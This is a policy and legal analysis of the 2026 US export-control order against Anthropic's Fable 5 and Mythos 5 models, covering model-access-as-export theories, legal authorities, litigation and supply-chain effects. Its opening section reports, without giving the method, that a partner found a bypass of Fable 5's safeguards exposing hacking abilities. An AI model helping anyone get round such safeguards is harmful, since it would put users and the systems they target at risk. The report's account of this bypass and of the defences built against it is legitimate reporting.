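The day after the order, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks also described the administration as reluctant to act and denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Fox Business also reported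 that the bypass gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic disputes almost all of this. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that the vulnerabilities the model found were minor and already known. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

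Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model tested could do that too, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models. If these results are right, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable 5 did not deny them the ability Amazon had demonstrated.

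Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outside experts also supported its position. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check its view. Kessler, the head of BIS, said at the July House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done this analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, S&P Global reported.

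Anthropic seems to have the better case on the technical question. The dispute over whether it refused to cooperate is harder to settle, and may be partly about what counts as a refusal. Anthropic evidently did not take the model down within 90 minutes, and it told officials that the flaw was minor. An official could honestly call that a refusal to act, even though Anthropic could also be truthful in saying it had never declined to make a repair.

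The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. It concerned Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted organizations. Concern about Chinese access may have played a role. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how the officials had learned of this. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

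### The easing and withdrawal of the order

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to meet officials, which they did almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under export control, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

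The model with more restricted access therefore became available again first, which makes sense if Commerce was mainly concerned with who used the models. An approved bank could again use a model with few safeguards against hacking, while a student could not use the version that had many such safeguards.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes its statement that a license was "no longer required". According to Spencer Fane, the letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

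- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with the government on standards for current and future releases
- to report malicious activity.

Commerce reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice or hearing.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also stops harmless programming requests more often, and Fable 5 passes these to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users soon complained about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes.

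Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and a large amount of computing power for testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on that criterion, so an agreed scale might have given the two sides something more specific to argue about on June 12.

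### What customers lost

The following table shows how the order affected access to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Users | Effect of the order | Return of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All customers | Lost access June 12 | July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | US organizations on Commerce's list | Lost access June 12 | After approval on June 26 |
| Mythos 5 | Other Glasswing partners | Lost access June 12 | After June 30, subject to further talks with the government |
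| Mythos Preview | Some early users, including Cisco and Dragos | Kept access | Not applicable |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | All customers | Kept access | Not applicable |

Customers lost access to Fable 5 on Anthropic's own site and API and on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its programming assistant. Requests through the web-hosting company Netlify were failing by the next morning, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify's status page marked the incident "resolved" two days later, but Fable 5 stayed offline until July.

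The loss also affected data centers outside the United States. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that AWS listed Fable 5 in its Northern Virginia and Stockholm regions on June 10. The listing doesn't prove that the model's weights were in Sweden, because AWS can route requests between regions. But a letter to a company in California led to the model's removal from the Stockholm region's catalog. AWS told customers that they could keep using every other model.

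Opus 4.8 was an obvious substitute for most customers. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail, while new requests went to a weaker model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their customer commitments, data-handling rules and validation procedures before switching. Customers that moved to Anthropic's other models had another problem later in June, when several of those models produced unusually many errors, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Nothing suggests that the order caused those errors.

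AWS restored access to Fable 5 quickly. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's models, got an answer from the model through AWS at 2:50 am Eastern time on July 1. AWS then listed the model in five regions, including Ireland and Tokyo, but Classmethod's attempts to use global routing failed. The same day, GitHub announced in a post, which TraeAI (2026) copied, that it had re-enabled Fable 5.

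No one seems to have published a measurement of how much work the shutdown disrupted outside the United States. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure isn't broken down by country and probably includes many people who never used the model. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, but he gave no numbers. The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 was only three days old and few organizations could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would probably do much more harm.

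### Reactions in Congress and abroad

In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, members of the House wrote that the order appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" and that it raised important questions for the wider US AI industry (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

At the July hearing, the Democrat Pramila Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Her colleague Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward. An executive order of June 2 had asked developers to voluntarily share powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow that process. His answer suggests that BIS saw the letter partly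 as a warning to other developers. By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved customers at the government's request.

European politicians who agree on little else concluded that their countries need control over AI. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for national control of AI from Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

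The EU also had a specific grievance. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended the arrangement days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learned that it would not join Glasswing, while Cisco and Dragos kept access to the older preview. The Next Web attributes this difference to the export rule, but the letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's caution may have played a part.

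Chatham House argues that cutting off allied governments and safety institutes weakens the cooperation needed in a shared crisis. Commerce could answer that Anthropic was free to provide Mythos 5 abroad again from June 30. But ENISA began testing the model only after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and ENISA could not yet use it.

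## Whether model weights and model access count as exports

Most of the people who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had used it by sending prompts to a server and had never received a copy of the model. The Commerce Department still treated this use as an export-control matter. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had expanded laws on transfers of sensitive technology to cover "the mere usage" of AI models.

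Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that such an order might control: a model's weights, the content it produces, and any access to the running model. A company that copies weights to another country sends a complete model there, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. An answer to a user abroad also leaves the United States, but it contains only text or code. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, the model stays where it is, and Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

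### Entry 4E091 and closed model weights

Model weights are easier to treat as an export than model access. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first control-list entry for weights, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that advanced models could help people without expertise make biological or chemical weapons and could support cyberattacks.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the entry covered the weights of closed models, which are models whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS planned to review license applications with a presumption of denial. The size of the threshold is easier to see with the H100, which performs 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

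10²⁶ ÷ (989.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10¹¹ seconds

That is about 3,200 years on one H100 at full speed. Chips run slower than that in real training runs. At 40% of full speed, 25,000 H100s would take just under four months.

BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain a model once its developer has published it. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, presumably because a buyer who could not get a license would download the better open model instead. A foreign developer could therefore loosen the US control by publishing an open model more powerful than the current best.

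The entry's effect on data centers abroad depended on who would receive the weights. A license exception allowed exports to end users in 18 allied places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. An American developer could have supplied covered weights to a German cloud company, but it would have needed a license to supply them to a Malaysian one, and BIS would probably have refused. But the entry did not cover queries, so users in Malaysia could have kept using the same model on a server in Japan.

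The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applied a foreign direct product rule to the weights of certain closed models trained outside the United States. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* added a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for further checks, for companies that rent out computing power to help certain foreign customers train a covered model. BIS was concerned that the customer would take the finished weights home.

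Companies had until May 15, 2025 to start complying. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had only begun rescinding the rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) described the rule in May 2026 as still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were already gone. Many accounts nevertheless treat BIS's announcement as the end of the entry. Harvard Law Review dates BIS's rescission of the rule to May 2025, and Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office.

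BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of the framework to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented chips, Morrison Foerster reported.

On the day of the Anthropic letter, the United States had a control-list entry for model weights that BIS had told its staff not to enforce. Commerce could have decided to enforce it, but that would not have had the same effect as the letter, because the entry covered copies of the weights, not answers to prompts, and had an exception for close allies. Commerce would also have had to revive a rule it had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

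No entry on the control list names model weights today. Closed weights of US origin are still subject to the EAR, presumably as EAR99 items. A developer can send EAR99 items to most countries without a license, but it generally needs one for an embargoed country such as Iran and may need one for a company on the Entity List or a user connected with Chinese military intelligence. BIS can also require a license by letter, and its January 2026 chip policy restricts what some buyers in China may do with weights trained on the chips they receive. Weights that a foreign company trains abroad are now harder to bring under the EAR, because training on American chips does not by itself make a model American.

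### Whether answering a prompt exports the model

Commerce has not published its legal reasoning for the June order, but the wording of its letters gives some clues. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the June 12 letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons inside the United States. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to "export" Mythos 5 to approved organizations and their foreign employees. These organizations had only ever used the model remotely, so Commerce evidently regarded access as an export of the model itself. Its argument seems to run as follows:

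1. The model is technology subject to the EAR.
2. Anthropic releases that technology to a foreign person when the model answers the person's prompt.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign person is an export.
4. BIS can therefore require a license before the model answers.

It is reasonable to classify the model as technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified weights as technology when it created control-list entry 4E091, since the E in the code stands for technology and a D would stand for software. One could object that weights are more like object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and a person can't read. This would matter for foreigners inside the United States, because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology and source code to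 them as an export, "but not object code".

Published technology and software are outside the EAR, and Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible defense for Anthropic because Fable 5 was so widely available. The defense looks weak because the public could use Fable 5 but not download it, and only selected organizations had access to Mythos 5. But the exclusion does create a difficulty for Commerce. If every answer gives the user the model's technology, Anthropic was already giving Fable 5's technology to anyone who signed up, which begins to look like publication. Commerce could reply that people are generally free to pass on published material, whereas Anthropic's terms limit what customers may do with the answers.

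The argument is weakest on release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology or source code when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" it, or when the company exchanges it with a foreign person orally or in writing. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The model's answer is a written exchange, but it gives the user the technology's output rather than the technology itself.

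BIS's earlier statements support this reading. Harvard Law Review quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology in it, nor does theoretical or potential access. BIS was concerned with what a person had actually learned. It had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

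Another paragraph of section 734.15 requires anyone who causes a release by using "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to have the same authorization as for an export. This does not seem to help Commerce, because the secret key that Anthropic gives its business customers only lets their programs send prompts to its models. A password for the server where Anthropic stores the weights could fall under the rule, because its holder could copy them.

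If answering a prompt did release technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the release would be a deemed export. The EAR treat a deemed export as going to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", as reproduced by CustomsMobile. For a user abroad, the EAR refer to an "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States, and Anthropic transmits an answer but not the model.

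The government has some room to argue that remote use of a powerful model is an export, because Congress wrote in ECRA that the term "includes" shipments, transmissions and releases, without limiting it to them. A court might accept that remote use is close enough to these examples. That would be a large step, because BIS's more detailed definitions support the opposite reading and the House thought new legislation was necessary to cover remote access.

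The territorial definition also fits poorly with a restriction on foreign nationals. If Anthropic exports its model by answering a prompt from Frankfurt, it does so whether the user is German or American. But Anthropic described the order as covering access by foreign nationals only.

These doubts affect what the letter required as well as whether it was lawful. Lutnick demanded a license for exporting the two models. If answering a prompt is not an export, the letter did not forbid it, and Anthropic could have continued serving its customers as long as it kept the weights away from its foreign employees. Few companies would test that interpretation under threat of criminal penalties, and the June 26 letter suggests that Commerce would have rejected it.

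### Distillation and dangerous answers

Commerce's best reply on release is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way. If a user can reproduce much of what a model does from its answers, it seems too simple to say that the user receives nothing of the model.

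Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, although the work is slow and difficult, but BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. On this view, giving someone access to a model is not a release merely because they might be able to extract its weights with a lot of work.

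The analogy is more useful for users inside the United States than for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. However, a foreign recipient of object code can run the program independently, which the user of a hosted model can't do.

Distillation also does not recover the original weights. It produces a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities, and it normally requires a great many of the original's answers. Commerce might cite distillation to justify requiring a license for customers who send millions of systematic queries. The case for calling access an export is much weaker when a hospital in Leeds asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

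Rozenshtein suggests another theory that avoids the problem of release. The EAR defines technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers might themselves qualify. If an answer contains information on how to develop a controlled item, the user plainly receives it, and the company has sent it abroad if the user is in another country.

The control list already covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", which is close to what worried the government. Intrusion software means programs that get past a computer's defenses to take data or change how it runs. The list makes an exception for vulnerability disclosure, in which someone reports a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. Detailed instructions for building an intrusion program could therefore need a license for some destinations, while a list of bugs sent to the maintainers of the affected software generally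 would not.

Most model answers would not need a license under this theory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* excludes from the EAR information that does not meet the definition of technology, such as poems and restaurant recommendations. It also excludes published information, even if a model explains it more clearly than the original source.

Lutnick's letter named the models, but Harvard Law Review objects that the letter did not mention individual answers or specify any controlled items the models might help develop. The answers also did not exist yet, so the letter at most concerned potential access to them.

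The government could reply that it had to restrict all foreign use because Anthropic's safeguards had failed and nobody could predict which answers would be dangerous. Rozenshtein accepts that a blanket ban might be justified as a precaution if the safeguards really were inadequate. But BIS ordinarily requires a license for particular disclosures of controlled technology, rather than for all contact with people who could make them. An American engineering firm whose experts know how to build controlled equipment needs a license to teach certain foreign clients how to build it, but not for every conversation its experts have with foreigners. Rozenshtein's theory more naturally supports a license requirement for specified kinds of answers than a ban on all foreign use.

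### The legal authorities behind the June letter

Even if access is an export, BIS needs a reason to require a license for it. Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, § 744.22 of the EAR, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is the part of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies.

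The military-intelligence provision is an odd basis for a ban on all foreign nationals, since the ban would cover people such as a Danish teacher who is unlikely to be an agent of Russian military intelligence. Commerce would probably answer that the provision also covers the risk of diversion, in which an item reaches a prohibited user through someone else. Axios reported that Lutnick's June 26 letter referred to Commerce's evaluation of "diversion risks". A Chinese intelligence officer could presumably use a false name or the teacher's account, and Anthropic had no reliable way to detect this.

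This argument has some force for Fable 5, which was open to the public. It is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had selected the organizations that could use it. It is weakest for Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. BIS's earlier letters about chips were broad too, but they concerned sales to particular countries or customers. Just Security therefore calls the method familiar and the breadth of the Anthropic order "unprecedented".

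Congress did not limit Section 4817 to military intelligence or to a short list of countries, so it does not have the same geographical problem. The difficulty is that the technologies must be identified through a process that involves other agencies and public notice and comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip it.

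Kessler, the head of BIS, told the July hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global reported. That answer is fair for a letter under § 744.22 but less convincing for § 4817, where the interagency process determines which technologies are eligible for controls.

Commerce could argue that the two provisions support each other, with § 744.22 supplying the power to send a letter and § 4817 the worldwide scope. It would still have to meet the conditions of each provision it relies on. Neither provision changes the meaning of "export", so they help Commerce only if giving access to a hosted model is an export.

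The Treasury Department's sanctions power looks better suited to services. Under the emergency-powers act IEEPA, its sanctions office can restrict transactions as well as exports, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. According to Harvard Law Review, however, this route is even shakier. The act's protection for informational materials might cover a model's answers, and the sanctions office has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. The existing emergency order on communications technology is also a poor fit, because the government designed it for risky imports.

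### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* could have tested these arguments. Legion, which makes litigation technology, filed the case in federal court in Washington in June 2026 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The company asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

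Legion disputes that cloud access to a model is a release under ECRA or the EAR. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials that the government may not restrict. That argument would matter even if access counted as an export, though the protection for such materials has exceptions.

No ruling or dismissal appears to have followed by early December 2026. The government can argue that Commerce ended the dispute by withdrawing the order. Legion can reasonably reply that a defendant usually cannot end a case by stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to resume it, as Commerce is. The Supreme Court applied that rule to the government in a 2024 case about the No Fly List.

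Because ECRA limits court review so tightly, a judge could still think Legion had the better reading of "release" and rule for the government.

BIS hasn't settled by rule whether using a hosted model can be an export, either. It removed the only control-list entry for weights without addressing the question. It described its November 2026 measure as a response to remote access to advanced chips and servers, and did not mention remote access to models.

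### Three cases

An American developer that copies a closed model's weights from Virginia to a server in Frankfurt is exporting them, even if it owns both servers, because it is sending an item out of the United States. Under the rules in force in December 2026, the developer probably needs no license as long as no prohibited user or use is involved. It would have needed one to copy Fable 5's weights on June 20, 2026. The weights remain subject to the EAR in Germany, so copying them from there to Malaysia would be a reexport.

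Storing an encrypted backup of the weights in Frankfurt may not be an export. Under § 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing technology abroad is not an export if the company protects it with end-to-end encryption that meets certain standards and keeps it out of certain countries. The exclusion is of little use to a company that wants to run the model in Frankfurt, because it would have to decrypt the weights there.

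If a user in Frankfurt prompts a model whose weights stay in Virginia, only the prompt and the answer cross the border. The better reading of the EAR is that the developer has not exported the model. It may have exported the answer if the answer contains technology subject to the EAR, but it would need a license only if that technology required one for Germany or for that user. Commerce evidently took a different view in June 2026. A developer that received a similar letter today would have to cut off the user or risk prosecution over a question that no court appears to have answered.

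The last case is a French engineer without US permanent residency who works on the model in California. No file crosses a border, but giving the engineer access to the weights may be a deemed export to France. The Harvard Law Review says this access is probably a release of technology. The developer can't rely on the fundamental research exemption in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, because it covers only research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

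If the weights count as object code, giving them to the engineer inside the United States is not a deemed export. It is also unclear what it means to inspect weights in a way that reveals technology. Nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers, but someone who can copy the file can take the whole model. BIS's 2016 statement about potential access suggests that permission to start a job on the server is not enough for a release, while being able to open and copy the file comes much closer to one.

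The developer probably needs no license for the French engineer under the current rules. Under the June 12 letter, Anthropic needed one for its own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that this could have excluded some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards. Commerce partly corrected this on June 26 by letting Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again.

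## What keeps running after a supplier receives an order

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within five hours of the June 2026 letter. An export order to a chip supplier would probably have no immediate effect on a foreign data center already using the supplier's chips. The chips don't need the supplier's permission to run a job, so the data center would keep working until it needed something new, such as a spare part or a software fix.

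The following table assumes that the chips arrived lawfully and that BIS has taken no action against the operator itself.

| Layer | Legal position after the order | What the supplier can stop | When the operator notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | The operator can generally keep using them | Nothing, according to Nvidia | When chips start to fail |
| Chips on order or in transit | Delivery needs a license unless a savings clause applies | Anything it has not yet delivered | On the delivery date |
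| Spare parts and repair | New parts may need a license | Parts and factory repairs | When its own spares run out |
| Drivers and firmware | Sending a new version abroad may need a license | Downloads and license keys | Usually weeks or months later |
| Technical support | Advice may need a license if it conveys controlled technology | Calls and site visits | At the next fault its staff can't fix |
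| Cloud management run from the United States | Remote use has generally not counted as an export | The whole service | Within minutes or hours |
| Hosted models | Commerce treated access as an export in June 2026 | The whole service | Within minutes or hours |

### Installed chips

An operator usually doesn't need a new license to keep using lawfully delivered chips, even if its supplier can no longer sell it more, because running a chip where it is already located is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

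Most of the ten prohibitions in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* concern shipments, but a few can affect a chip that has not moved. General Prohibition Nine bars violating the conditions of a license, so an operator that received its chips on condition that it screen its customers has to keep screening them. An operator may also need a license if it rents too much computing power to Chinese companies, and under the 90-day provision this includes companies it was already serving. General Prohibition Ten covers chips involved in an earlier violation.

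### Chips on order and in transit

A supplier that needs a license can hold back anything it has not yet delivered. For an operator still building its data center, this is likely to be the largest immediate loss.

When BIS tightens a published rule, it often includes a savings clause, which lets shipments already on their way arrive under the old rule. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* describes the clause in an April 2024 chip rule. The clause covered goods that, on April 4, 2024, were on a dock for loading, on a lighter (a boat that carries cargo to a ship), aboard an exporting carrier or on their way to a port of export. The goods also had to be moving under an actual order. A server that the buyer had paid for but was still in the manufacturer's warehouse would not have qualified.

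The 30-day grace period in the November 2026 rule is also a savings clause, which Morrison Foerster calls "conditional". If the 30 days run from the day the rule took effect, the clause expires on December 19, 2026. If it uses the same test as the 2024 clause, a server that left Taiwan for Malaysia on November 18 could arrive without the new license, but one that left on November 20 could not. Thirty days is ample for air freight and usually enough for a ship on that route, so the departure date would matter more than the deadline.

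A savings clause suspends only the requirement the new rule introduced. A shipment to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary already needed a license in October 2026, so the clause would not exempt it. An "is informed" letter normally has no savings clause, so the supplier may have to ask the carrier to hold or return a shipment that has already left the factory.

### Spare parts and repair

Operators replace fans, power supplies, cables and memory as well as processors. Many of these parts come from several manufacturers and need no license for most countries. A failed H100 is harder to replace because the replacement is also an advanced chip.

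The EAR's license exception for Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment (RPL) allows a supplier to replace parts one for one in lawfully exported equipment. The replacement can't be an upgrade, and the old part must be destroyed or returned. The supplier also can't use the exception to build up a new stock of spares abroad, so an operator with a failed chip might qualify, but one that wanted 100 extra chips in case of later failures would not. BIS amended its license exceptions in November 2026, so a supplier would need to check the current conditions.

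Whether a supplier can replace broken chips without a license also depends on the type of restriction. BIS explains that the ordinary license exceptions apply only to the first three general prohibitions, which cover controls based mainly on the item and its destination. They generally don't override the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744. If BIS published a rule requiring a license for H100s going to Malaysia, the exception might still allow replacements. But if it sent Nvidia a letter under Part 744 covering the same chips, Nvidia would probably need a license even to replace a broken one, unless the letter said otherwise.

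An operator under a denial order is in the worst position. The standard terms, in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, bar everyone from servicing US-exported items that the operator owns, possesses or controls. Servicing means "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing". The ban also covers the operator's equipment of any origin if the work would use a US-exported item.

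Chips can stay in use without their maker's help if operators find another company to repair them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from China. One said it fixed up to 500 a month, for roughly $1,400 to $2,800 each. These companies may not be able to supply every component, though, and their work can itself violate US law if they know the chips were exported illegally.

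### Drivers, firmware and technical support

Firmware is the low-level software stored on the hardware. Like drivers, it keeps working after an order because the operator already has a copy, but the order affects the next version.

BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a remotely hosted program also stayed outside the controls only if the foreign user did not receive certain items, including a software license key. Renewing a subscription can therefore raise an export question even when the operator downloads nothing new. Some Nvidia software checks for a valid license and slows down without one. The operator can run the license server on its own premises or use one that Nvidia hosts, and it would probably notice a cutoff sooner with the Nvidia-hosted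 server.

Some updates don't need permission. Nvidia publishes the source code of one part of its Linux driver, and published software generally falls outside the EAR. Another license exception allows a supplier to send updates that only fix errors in software it lawfully supplied. Like the exception for replacement parts, it generally doesn't apply if BIS has restricted the operator under Part 744.

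A data center could run for months on old drivers, but the security risk would grow. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's container software, which keeps customers' programs apart on a shared machine. A malicious customer could use the flaw to take control of the whole server. An operator that could not get the fix would have had to change its configuration or stop sharing its servers between customers.

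BIS has sometimes treated updates for existing equipment more leniently than new sales. It put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 but within days issued a temporary license that let suppliers support Huawei's existing networks and phones. BIS renewed the license several times before letting it expire in August 2020, so customers had more than a year of support that they could not have counted on when BIS listed the company.

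Technical support can stop quickly. Telling an operator to restart a server is not an export, but sending a controlled repair manual may require a license, and a supplier may stop all support rather than check each conversation. In October 2022, after BIS restricted what US persons could do for advanced chip factories in China, American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the Chinese memory manufacturer YMTC within days. A data center needs fewer visiting specialists than a chip factory, so losing them would do less damage. The loss would matter most to a new operator whose staff had never rebuilt a cluster network.

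### Cloud management and hosted models

Some data centers abroad depend on management software that runs in the United States. BIS earlier took the view that letting foreigners use such software remotely was not an export, as long as they received no code, license key or controlled technology. A letter about chips would not necessarily require an American company to shut down the management service. But the company could shut it down in minutes, either by choice or because a broader order required it.

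The chips might keep running even if the supplier cuts off the service that manages them. Amazon's Outposts, for example, are racks of AWS equipment that stand in a customer's own building but are managed from an AWS region. According to AWS's documentation, programs already running on an Outpost can continue if it loses its connection to the region, but the customer can't start or stop machines. An operator cut off in this way could recover by installing local management software, though moving live customers to the new system could take weeks.

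In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy because of EU sanctions, cutting off the company's access to its email and documents. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. The case did not involve a US export order, but it illustrates how quickly a foreign company can lose a service that an American supplier runs.

The provider of a hosted model has the same control, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. An operator's customers may notice the loss of access before its engineers do, particularly if the operator has built the model into its own products. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model aliases and fallback settings, because a program might send requests to a suspended model without naming it directly.

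A model is much harder to stop once the operator has downloaded its weights. If an operator in Johor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can withhold the next version but can't switch off the current one.

### How a past violation can end support

Under General Prohibition Ten, a company that knows of an export violation involving an item may not use, service or resell it. Foreign companies must comply too, and no license exception applies.

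Suppose a trader shipped 200 H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in 2025 without the required license. The subsidiary sold them to a Malaysian operator, which knew nothing about the violation. In 2027 one chip fails, and the operator asks Nvidia to repair it. Nvidia traces the serial number to the original sale and learns that the trader had no license. It can't lawfully repair the chip or support the other 199 without BIS's permission. If Nvidia tells the operator why, the operator also has a problem, because it now knows it is using illegally exported chips.

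Each later use or repair can be a separate violation. The operator may therefore still be liable in 2031, even if the deadline for BIS to penalize the trader for the 2025 shipment has passed.

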